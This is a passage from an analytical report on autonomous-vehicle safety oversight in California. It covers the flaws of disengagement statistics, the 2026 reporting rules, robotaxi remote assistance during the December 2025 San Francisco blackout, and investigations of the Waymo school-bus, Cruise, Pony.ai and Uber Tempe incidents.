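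Later studies used software to analyse the descriptions. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) used natural language processing to extract causes and effects from the reports for 2014 to 2020, and describes the raw data as thorough and specific. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* grouped the 2023 entries by similar wording and labelled each group by hand. It cites the study of the 2017–2021 reports, which instead found the data very repetitive and often too thin to reconstruct what had happened.

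The less favourable view seems more accurate, and it also limits the machine-learning results. If a company's staff describe hundreds of events with the same stock phrase, the software will group them together even if they were very different on the road, so the size of a group partly reflects the company's writing habits.

*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* also cites an estimate of one accident for every 178 disengagements as evidence that disengagements rarely lead to accidents. The general point agrees with Waymo's simulations, but the ratio itself is less informative because it depends on how many takeovers companies report. If they had reported twice as many, the ratio would have been one in 356 with no change in how the cars drove.

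### Why miles per disengagement misleads

The DMV warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", but people still used them to compare companies, usually by dividing each company's miles by its disengagements.

Comparing companies' disengagement rates assumes that they counted the same thing. Robohub called disengagements a "messy statistic" because different teams reported different things, and The Robot Report notes that each company had to decide what qualified. In a Waymo paper, Schwall and colleagues counted every time the automated mode was switched off, which around Phoenix came to at least once every 210 miles. Under California's narrower definition, Waymo reported about one disengagement every 10,000 miles for 2018 and 2019, a rate nearly 50 times lower. The roads were different, but the definition probably accounts for most of the gap. A company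 with the same takeovers that judged one in 25 of them reportable, instead of one in 50, would have reported twice the rate.

Companies also chose where to test. Suppose two companies use identical software, which needs a takeover every 2,000 miles downtown and every 40,000 miles on a freeway. One does 90% of its driving downtown and the other does 90% on freeways. Over 100,000 miles, the first has about 45 disengagements and the second about 7. The second company averages about 13,800 miles per disengagement, six times the first company's 2,200, only because of its route. *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025) asked the state to require mileage by place, type of road and time of day, which would have made this distortion visible.

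The score may also have discouraged precautionary takeovers, since a company worried about bad publicity could tell its test drivers to wait longer before intervening. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* points out that rates may fall as drivers come to trust a vehicle, even if the system is no better. A falling disengagement rate could therefore reflect better software or more complacent supervisors, like the trusting drivers who crashed in Victor's test-track experiment.

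Besides asking for better data, SFCTA wanted the state to set a maximum disengagement rate, along with limits on crashes and other events, and to act against companies that exceeded them. Limits would make sense for crashes, which are hard to exclude by changing the definition, but a limit on disengagements would put a company's permit at risk every time a test driver was cautious.

### How much chance can explain

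Many of the counts were small enough that luck would matter even if every company used the same definition on the same roads. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles, and one reports 4 disengagements and the other 10. The first appears two and a half times as good, with 25,000 miles per disengagement against 10,000.

If disengagements happen independently at a steady average rate, the probability of seeing exactly *k* of them when the true average is *m* is:

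*mᵏ* · *e⁻ᵐ* / *k*!

Here *e* is a constant, about 2.718, and *k*! means *k* multiplied by every positive whole number below it. A company would see 4 or more disengagements only 2.5% of the time if its true average were 1.1, and 4 or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were 10.2. A count of 4 is therefore compatible with a true average anywhere from about 1 to 10. The same calculation for a count of 10 gives about 5 to 18.

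The ranges overlap, which suggests that the companies may not differ, but ranges can overlap even when there is a real difference, so a direct test is better. If the two companies were equally good, each of the 14 disengagements would be as likely to belong to one as to the other, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would occur about 18% of the time. Most people would consider that weak evidence that the companies differ.

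The gap between the top two companies in Crowe's 2020 ranking could be due to chance. Waymo came first with 29,945 miles per disengagement and Cruise second with 28,520, a difference of 5%. All the companies together drove under 2 million miles that year, so at those rates neither could have had more than about 70 disengagements. Chance alone can easily move a count of 70 by a fifth in either direction, and smaller counts by more.

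At Waymo's 2025 rate, Zoox would have had about 63 disengagements over its mileage, but it had 20. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large, so the two companies differ in some real way, though the difference could be in how they define a disengagement or where they drive instead of in their software. Zoox's 20 disengagements are compatible with anything from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement, so the published figure of 60,682 is much less precise than it looks.

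The ranges are probably too narrow, because disengagements are not independent. If the software handles a new set of roadworks badly and the car passes it every day for two weeks, that one weakness may produce a dozen entries.

### From a bigger record to a new one

The DMV at first planned to collect more disengagement data. Its 2024 draft replaced yearly reports with monthly ones and extended reporting to companies with deployment permits. SFMTA (2024), the agency that runs San Francisco's streets and public transport, welcomed both changes. The formal proposal of April 2025 still included monthly disengagement reports (Mondaq, *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get a Revised Regulatory Load*).

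By December 2025 the California DMV had dropped disengagement reports. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* says that commenters had warned of burdensome overreporting of routine events and had suggested reporting system failures instead. The department's final explanation identifies the opponents more directly, stating that the industry was "collectively opposed to expanding disengagement reporting". The department accepted the industry's argument that disengagements often happened for discretionary or routine reasons, and concluded that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

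The rules adopted in April 2026 divide the old subject among several kinds of report. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out who files what:

| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Takeovers caused by system failures | Monthly | No | Quarterly, Level 3 only |
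| Immobilised vehicles | No | Monthly | Quarterly, Levels 4 and 5 |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | No |

Crash reporting began immediately and follows the federal format. Monthly reporting of the rest started on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September.

Under the new definition, a system failure is a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The company must report each time a test driver takes over in response to one. The report must include the time, the coordinates, a description that a non-technical reader can follow, and a cause from a set list that includes software, hardware, weather, construction and the actions of other road users. Researchers had previously devised their own categories of causes.

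When a vehicle is immobilised, the company must report how many minutes it stood in the road before a person drove it away, what staff tried first, and whether it blocked emergency crews or rail tracks. The company must also report whether several of its vehicles stopped at the same time.

A hard-braking event occurs when a car slows by at least 3 metres per second, decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. A car that brakes sharply from 35 mph to 28 mph would just qualify. The company must report what kinds of object triggered the braking and how fast the car was approaching them. These reports could reveal cases of phantom braking, when a car stops for something harmless, that a test driver might not have treated as a reason to take over.

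The most valuable addition may be a simple requirement that companies with deployment permits report their mileage to the DMV. They never had to before, and SFCTA had called this a major gap because nobody can calculate a crash rate without mileage. The DMV can now calculate one for every commercial service in the state.

### What critics say the state has lost

The main loss is the record of precautionary takeovers. The DMV says that the new reports leave out cases in which a test driver steps in without a system failure, and presents this as an advantage over the old rule. It describes the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including routine ones, but the definition was narrower. It covered takeovers that safety required, and Schwall and colleagues described it as limited to "certain safety-relevant disengagements". If the regulator itself understood the rule so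 broadly, it is not surprising that companies applied it in different ways. But this confusion is as much a reason to write a clearer definition as to abolish the reports.

The published account of the four Phoenix takeovers in which another driver squeezed past a turning Waymo doesn't suggest that a sensor or computer had broken. Whether such an event counts as a system failure depends on how one reads "reliably". It counts on a strict reading, because software that turns into passing cars isn't driving reliably, but not on a lenient one, because every component was working. The DMV's list of causes includes other road users' actions, which suggests that the department intended the strict reading, but companies will be the first to apply the definition. SFMTA (2025) did not necessarily oppose replacing the old reports, but it called the new term "entirely subjective" and possibly worse than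 the one it replaced.

The hard-braking reports are unlikely to fill this gap. They cover braking by the software, so they leave out cases where the car fails to brake and its test driver has to. SFMTA also pointed out that almost no street in San Francisco, apart from freeways, has a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The city where most of California's automated driving has taken place may therefore produce almost no braking reports, even though it is full of pedestrians and cyclists, who can be killed at lower speeds. The DMV set the 35 mph threshold because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads, and because it feared that reports of harmless braking would mislead the public. SFMTA proposed including any braking that involved a pedestrian or cyclist, whatever the speed limit. That would have addressed the DMV's concern about the volume of reports while still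 covering city streets.

SFMTA found a similar gap in the definition of an immobilised vehicle, which covers only a car that someone has to drive away or retrieve. A car that waits in traffic for half an hour for a remote assistant and then drives off may not count. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times. The Assembly briefing cites the blackout as an example of immobilisation but also says that the cars ultimately completed their trips. Under the rule's wording, a company could leave most of those stops out of its report.

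Critics also expect to see less of the data. In 2018 a Consumer Watchdog director called crash and disengagement reports "a window into the state of self-driving technology". SFMTA was concerned that the DMV was moving away from publishing such data for independent researchers, and asked to see the reporting templates, which the department seemed to intend only for manufacturers. The new rules also don't require companies to break down their mileage by city or county, so outsiders still can't tell whether a poor record reflects difficult routes or poor driving.

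## Remote staff who help driverless cars

California's new reports will show how long a stranded driverless car blocked a lane, but not how often remote staff helped cars that kept moving. The companies do not disclose that number. Most of what they have disclosed about remote help comes from letters that Aurora (2026) and six other developers sent to a US senator, and from filings about an evening in December 2025 when Waymo's remote staff could not keep up.

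### A request and its answer

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that reaches a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The software can't be sure which lane the cones close, so it sends a question to a pool of remote assistants, none of whom has been watching the car. The question goes to an available assistant whom Waymo has certified for that type of request.

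The remote worker sees live video from the car's outside cameras, which she can rewind, and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. Zoox's staff can also see what the car is about to do. The worker may reply with a single fact, such as which lane is closed. She can also tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path for it to consider. The exchange typically lasts seconds, according to Waymo's letter. She then returns to the pool of available staff.

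Other developers have the car propose a plan first, much as Germany's rules for technical supervisors do. When a Motional vehicle meets a blocked pick-up area, it stops and sends a plan to a remote worker, who approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row. May Mobility's staff approve or suggest actions that the vehicle is not allowed to take on its own.

The software keeps driving while it receives advice, and may reject it. In one of Waymo's example videos, a worker suggested a path, but the car waited to take it because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road cleared, the car backed up to make room. If advice can't solve the problem, Waymo sends someone to fetch the car. If nobody answers a request from an Aurora truck, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

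### Driving from a distance

Tesla gives its remote staff more power. They can move a car a short way forwards or backwards, lock its doors, restart its systems and change its destination. If all of that fails, they can drive it remotely at up to 10 mph, but they can take control only when it is moving at 2 mph or less. Tesla says this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for a police officer or a Tesla employee to reach it.

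Waymo says it has never used remote drivers, but it has built a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained worker could move it forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, until it is out of the way. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. The Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide do use remote drivers, according to Miller.

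The speed limits are low because of delay. Suppose video takes a quarter of a second to reach the worker and her command takes another quarter of a second to reach the car. In that half second, the car travels about 2.2 metres at 10 mph and more than 13 metres at 60 mph. Her reaction time adds to this distance. Delay matters less for advice, because the car checks its surroundings again before acting on it.

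### What seven companies told a senator

Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions to seven developers on 3 February 2026. His office published its findings on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The table combines those findings with the companies' letters.

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay | May staff drive the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
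| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad (medians) | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Zoox | United States | Worst case 333 ms | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, worst case 500 ms | No |
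| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |

None of the seven companies would say how often its staff help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. It also called the raw number immaterial, because its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers. May Mobility argued that companies don't measure requests in a standard way, so the numbers could mislead. Nuro cited security and privacy as well as confidentiality. Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies".

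May Mobility has a point, as California's disengagement reports showed, but a regulator could write a common definition. Protecting trade secrets is a reason to keep the figures out of a public letter, but not a reason to withhold them from a regulator that would hold them in confidence.

Markey's staff also criticised the spread in average delays, from 100 to 300 milliseconds, and the lack of any federal standard. They cite 2019 research that found remote driving could become dangerous at 300 milliseconds. They admit that nobody has found the delay at which remote advice becomes dangerous.

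When remote staff advise a car, the network is probably the least important part of the delay. Waymo's connection to its staff in the Philippines is 100 milliseconds slower in each direction than the one to its American staff, and a pedestrian walks less than 30 centimetres in that extra fifth of a second. If the worker needs ten seconds to look at the scene and answer, the pedestrian walks about 14 metres. The car therefore has to check the advice against what is in front of it now.

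That check catches only the dangers that the software itself can recognise. Every company assured Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. His staff replied that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information.

Waymo was also the only company with remote staff abroad. Its chief safety officer disclosed the overseas staff at a Senate hearing the day after Markey sent his letters. About half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences, but Markey's staff consider a US licence the minimum. Waymo says it trains these workers in local road rules and leaves the most complex tasks, such as dealing with police after a collision, to a senior team in the United States.

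Senator Edward J. Markey announced that he had asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate and was drafting a bill on the location and qualifications of remote staff, delays and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). California's Senate Bill 1246 probably won't affect the workers he mostly asked about, because its location rule covers remote drivers, not assistants.

### Seventy workers for 3,000 cars

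Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

Whether 70 workers are enough depends on numbers that Waymo has not published, so this example uses invented ones. If each car sends one request an hour and each request takes a worker 30 seconds, the fleet creates 25 hours of work every hour, which keeps an average of 25 of the 70 workers busy.

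If requests become four times as frequent, the work needs 100 people. The 70 on duty can answer 8,400 requests an hour, but 12,000 arrive, so at first the queue grows by 60 cars a minute. The growth slows because waiting cars send no new requests. The fleet settles with about 2,100 cars driving and 900, or 30%, standing still, each for more than six minutes at a time.

The company's ordinary experience would not warn it that its remote staff could fall behind. In this example, requests could rise to about 2.7 times their usual level before that happened. In practice, staff would fall behind sooner, because requests arrive in bunches and not every worker is certified for every type.

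A local event can be enough to leave too few remote staff to answer every car. Suppose the traffic lights fail in an area with 829 driverless cars, and each car needs an answer at a junction every five minutes. If each answer takes 30 seconds, the cars would need 83 workers, more than Waymo had on duty for its whole fleet two months after the San Francisco blackout.

### The San Francisco blackout

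On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But because of a precaution Waymo had added in its early days of service, a car would sometimes send a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it could cross.

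Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, that its cars first met dark traffic lights around noon and had no notable trouble for hours. At about 5 pm, it reported, the cars' requests for confirmation from remote staff rose far above their usual volume and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions until someone replied. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

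Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area, and the company counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, at least 63 cases by SFCTA's count, people had to fetch the car. Waymo at first claimed the number of stops was confidential, and The Voice of San Francisco mentions a report that a judge reprimanded the company for withholding it.

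The figure is hard to interpret. Waymo says it includes some cars that were waiting in ordinary congestion and not because of dark lights. But it also counts a two-minute stop the same as a 40-minute one, and Waymo has not said how long the stops lasted. The company also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so most crossings apparently went well.

San Francisco's records show that some of the long stops delayed emergency crews. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm and came upon a disabled Waymo car on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire. A dispatcher who called about that car was still on hold 21 minutes after the city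 had first told robotaxi companies to avoid the area.

Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline between about 3 and 8 pm, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The city was also taking about 40% more emergency calls than usual that day. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once. The city received the most reports about driverless cars between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped offering rides, perhaps because the cars still had to cross dark junctions on their way back. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved, but the city recorded at least four incidents in which crews moved cars.

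According to SFCTA, Waymo blamed the request backlog for slow answers to both its cars and hotline callers. The backlog can't fully explain the hotline delays, because one evening in June 2025, when there was no blackout, dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

### Fewer questions or more staff

Waymo's main remedy was a software change that lets it mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there cross dark junctions with less hesitation. Waymo's director of product management told a city hearing in March 2026 that in such cases the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly rise.

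This fix is sensible by the break-even rule. The cars could already cross a dark junction, so a person who confirmed the decision had few errors to catch, and the wait itself did harm. In the staffing example, cutting requests by three quarters relieves the queue as much as quadrupling the staff, and a software setting can do it within minutes. The drawback is that nobody will catch a car's occasional mistake at a junction in a marked region.

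But the fix covers only blackouts. After an earthquake, cars would face fallen bricks, closed bridges and improvised detours, each a different problem that no blackout setting could solve. Koopman made this point in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) and said regulators should demand proof that companies could handle an earthquake. San Francisco asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to rehearse them with city agencies. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to say when it would have more capacity to respond.

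Delays depend on how a company sorts requests for help as well as how many staff answer them. Soon after the blackout, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith offered several possible explanations for the jams in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars might have lost their wireless connection or refused every suggestion from staff. Or the company might have ranked and assigned requests poorly, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo's later account best fits a backlog of requests. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In such a jam, answering requests in order of arrival wastes time, because the car at the front has to move before advice can help the cars behind it.

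*FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a language model that receives a small message from each car with the nearby lanes, detected objects and planned path. The model explains the scene to the worker, who would otherwise lose time working out what is happening each time she switches cars. To help rank the cars, it also scores the urgency of each plan, from 0 (safe and efficient) through 5 (safe but inefficient) to 10 (immediate danger).

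Because the system would score every car, not just those that request help, it might find some that should have called and didn't. It would miss others because the message contains only what the car has detected. A car that failed to detect a broken-down trailer would report an empty lane. The scale also works better for collisions than for blackouts. A car stopped at a junction where the traffic lights have lost power is safe but inefficient, so it scores a 5 unless the model has information that an ambulance is behind it.

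### Whether frequent help means weak autonomy

Markey's staff wrote that if remote workers often step in, the cars "still rely heavily on human intervention", whatever the companies claim. Miller replies that none of this was secret, because Waymo described the system in 2024, and that the work is closer to air traffic control than to driving.

Based on Waymo's published figures, its remote staff can't be secretly driving the cars. With 70 people on duty at all times, staff work 11,760 hours a week. Waymo provides over 400,000 paid trips a week, so staff can spend at most about 1.8 minutes on each trip on average, even if they never rest. But those hours would also be enough for a 30-second answer every three miles, which many passengers would call frequent.

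Even an accurate request rate would not show how good a car's software is, because frequent requests may reflect either weak software or careful design. Waymo says its cars sometimes send a request when they could confidently go ahead without an answer. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, and it credits better software for the drop. That is plausible, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request increased, and Motional gave no totals.

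A better test of autonomy is what the car does when no answer comes. Waymo told Markey that its cars usually resolve their questions alone, but it told the commission that cars at dark junctions wait until a person has dealt with the request. Both accounts can be true if they describe different types of request. At a dark junction, the car depends on the worker even if she always says yes, because it doesn't move until she does.

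Three figures would therefore be more useful than the number of requests: the share that a person had to answer, the share of answers that changed the car's plan, and the time cars spent stopped in a traffic lane while waiting. Markey asked the companies for the second figure, but they did not provide it.

### When stopping is not the safe choice

A car that stops when in doubt follows the usual idea of a minimal risk condition. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue that this idea assumes other road users can adapt to a stationary car. They list 11 incidents to show that this often isn't so. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. In 2024, several driverless cars in Austin pulled over in a storm and partly blocked a ramp. Tandon and colleagues want cars that recognise officials, understand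 gestures and spoken instructions, and accept more remote guidance.

The list shows that stopping can do harm, but not how often, because Tandon and colleagues collected the incidents from news reports, hearings and public records and did not count the stops that prevented a crash. Some of their cases, such as a car that drove away from police officers, do not involve stopping. Relying more on remote guidance would not have helped at 5 pm on the day of the blackout, because it had run short.

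Stopping is still a good first response to doubt, since a short wait costs little. The cost rises with time. Let *p* be the chance that crossing without confirmation causes a crash that a worker would have prevented, *L* the damage from that crash, *c* the cost of blocking the junction for a minute and *t* the expected wait in minutes. Waiting is the better choice only while:

*c* · *t* < *p* · *L*

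Waymo introduced its confirmation requests when its fleet was small and the wait for a reply was presumably only seconds. On the evening of the blackout the wait rose to many minutes, but the cars did not change their behaviour. A company could send its cars the current waiting time, so that they pull over or cross carefully when the queue is long.

Each minute of delay can also suddenly become more harmful, as it does when an ambulance arrives. After a fatal shooting in Austin in 2026, a Waymo car stopped in the road and blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports the company's timings, in which a police officer got into the car after about 30 seconds and needed nearly a minute more, while talking to Waymo, to switch off the automated system and drive into a parking garage. The whole episode took under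 three minutes, which was quick compared with the blackout, but it took an officer away from a shooting.

Smith thinks the problem affects what a company may call its cars. He would class a car as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote assistance. If it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label. He has pressed SAE International for four years to set a minimum standard for what counts as minimal risk. With such a standard, a company would have to show that its cars can get out of a junction without an answer from remote staff before it could describe them as Level 4.

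## Investigations of interventions that failed

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars waited too long for answers from remote staff. About three weeks later, remote staff gave a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, a wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that looks for the causes of accidents but does not assign legal blame, opened an investigation into the Austin case. Its investigators can obtain recordings that companies rarely publish.

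### A wrong answer in Austin

Shortly before 8 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended two stop arms, the hinged signs on its side that tell drivers to wait. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, puts the events in this order:

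1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, this time on the Waymo car's side of the road.
5. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

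Nobody crashed. The car had already made the right decision when it stopped, and the assistant's answer cancelled it.

The board has not published what the assistant saw, how long they looked or why they answered "No". Four cars had driven past the bus by then, which may have made the scene look like ordinary traffic, but that is a guess. The assistant was in the United States, so Waymo's use of workers in the Philippines, which had worried Senator Markey's staff, does not explain the answer.

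Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice. That works when a remote assistant suggests a path and the car's sensors detect a cyclist on it. Here the car was asking about the very thing its software was unsure of, so it had less to check the answer against. It still had some evidence, though, and a good design would weigh the answer against it. Let *p* be the software's own estimate that the signals are on, and *w* the chance that an assistant answers wrongly. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is:

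*p* · *w* / (*p* · *w* + (1 − *p*) · (1 − *w*))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software is 90% sure children are getting on or off, and that assistants are wrong once in 50 answers. After a "No", there is still about a 16% chance that children are getting on or off. Waiting takes only about half a minute, so the car should stay where it is. A second "No" from someone who judged independently would reduce the chance to about 0.4%. The EU's rule for face recognition, which requires two people to confirm a match separately, follows the same logic. Here, though, two people looking at the same poor video may make the same mistake.

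The NTSB intends to issue safety recommendations. Its investigation could take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis*.

### The software fault that came first

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months before that, for a different reason. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, describes a car in Atlanta that stopped for a bus on 22 September 2025. The car then drove around the front of the bus and along its far side, near children who were getting off.

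Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the road, even without any human error.

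Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 so that remaining stopped for a school bus took priority. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with the fault. The update could not have prevented the January incident, in which the car remained stopped until a person told it that the signals were off.

A software fault and a wrong answer from remote staff look the same from the pavement, because in both cases the car stops for a bus and then drives past it. This matters for the recall query that the regulator opened on 9 November 2026, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to check whether the company's software update worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Some may have been caused by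 the old fault, some by a new one, and some by more wrong answers from remote staff. The regulator says it will determine the causes, which it can do only with Waymo's logs. If wrong answers explain several incidents, another software update of the same kind will not help.

Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had "received no citations since March 2026". This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a citation requires a camera or a police officer to catch the car, and schools were on holiday for part of that time.

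The company also argues that its cars do better around school buses than people do. Human drivers in the Austin school district committed more than 10,000 violations a year, and five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were ordinary cars. Comparing the two groups requires a rate of violations per encounter, which neither figure gives.

According to Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, the Austin school district also asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until they obeyed the law, and Waymo refused. The district had no power to compel it. Even California's newer power to close an area to a fleet is for emergencies, and would not clearly cover daily school pick-ups and drop-offs.

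### Cruise: a car that moved again

In Austin, the car sent its question to the wrong person, or sent the right person a poor question. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Then, without consulting a human, it started again and dragged her about 20 feet.

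The engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data for Cruise, which published the results in January 2024. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and responded as programmed, by pulling over out of traffic to reach a minimal risk condition, while a person was underneath the car. The car reached about 7 mph and stopped only when the software detected that its wheels were turning unevenly. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

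Cruise had remote staff on duty that evening. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that the car sent the staff a 14-second video within seconds of the crash. The video showed the collision but not the dragging. The car moved 20 feet, speeding up to 7 mph and then slowing to a stop, which would take about four seconds, so the dragging had probably ended before anyone could have watched the whole video.

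California has since required remote staff to be able to immobilise a car. That power could have made a difference here only if someone had used it in those four seconds, and the staff had no reason to expect the car to move.

It could have helped if the cars had stayed still by default after any impact that might involve a person. They would have moved again only once someone had looked at the cameras. Blocking a lane for a minute late in the evening does little harm, whereas dragging someone can kill them, so waiting is much the better choice. Cruise made a similar change in November 2023, when it recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would remain stationary after certain crashes.

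The dispute that followed was mostly about disclosure. The DMV withdrew Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had shown officials video of the crash but paused it before the dragging, according to the California State Assembly briefing. Cruise's law firm found that employees had meant to play the whole video, that a bad internet connection had probably interfered, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with the federal regulator and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors then stopped funding the robotaxi service. If the DMV had known only about the first stop, it would have had no reason to ask why the car moved again, and the fault might have remained in the fleet.

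### Pony.ai: a handover to nobody

People had even less time to intervene in the October 2021 Pony.ai crash in Fremont, California. A false alarm from a diagnostic program shut down the driving system, and the car hit a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds.

It seems clear that nobody was at the wheel, because the permit the DMV revoked was for testing without a driver. The crash injured no one.

Nobody was aboard, so only a remote worker could have helped, and 2.5 seconds is too short for that. At 35 mph the car would cover about 39 metres in that time. Sending video out and a command back would take half a second, and a remote worker who had not been watching this car would need most of the remaining two seconds just to understand that it had lost its driving system.

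A Level 4 car is supposed to perform its own fallback, but in this one the shutdown apparently disabled the software that should have stopped the car safely. Waymo's cars have a second computer for this situation, which can stop the car when the main one fails.

The diagnostic program also filled the role that a person normally has in the break-even rule. It monitored the driving software, wrongly detected a fault, and cancelled sound decisions. Automatic monitors therefore need the same scrutiny as human ones. A monitor that shuts down a healthy system once in a million checks may do more harm than good if each shutdown leaves a moving car with nothing in control.

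Pony.ai corrected the code at once, and its recall covered only three vehicles. The federal regulator accepted this as sufficient. The correction removes one cause of false alarms but does not address what the car would do if its driving system shut down for another reason, such as a computer fault.

### Tempe: a driver who looked up too late

Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, did have someone at the wheel. On 18 March 2018, at 9:58 pm, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing when the car, a modified Volvo, hit and killed her. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds from the car's own data and a camera that faced the test driver:

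| Seconds before impact | What the software registered | Car and driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing yet | Driver looks down |
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still | |
| 2.5 | A bicycle travelling along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | An unknown object partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around it |
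| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Software withholds braking for one second |
| 1 | | Driver looks up |
| 0.2 | A collision still ahead | Alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | | Driver turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its label for her, it discarded the record of where she had been. As she walked steadily across the road, it therefore repeatedly treated her as a new object that was standing still or moving along a lane. The software did not account for people crossing away from marked crossings, although Uber trained its test drivers to watch for them.

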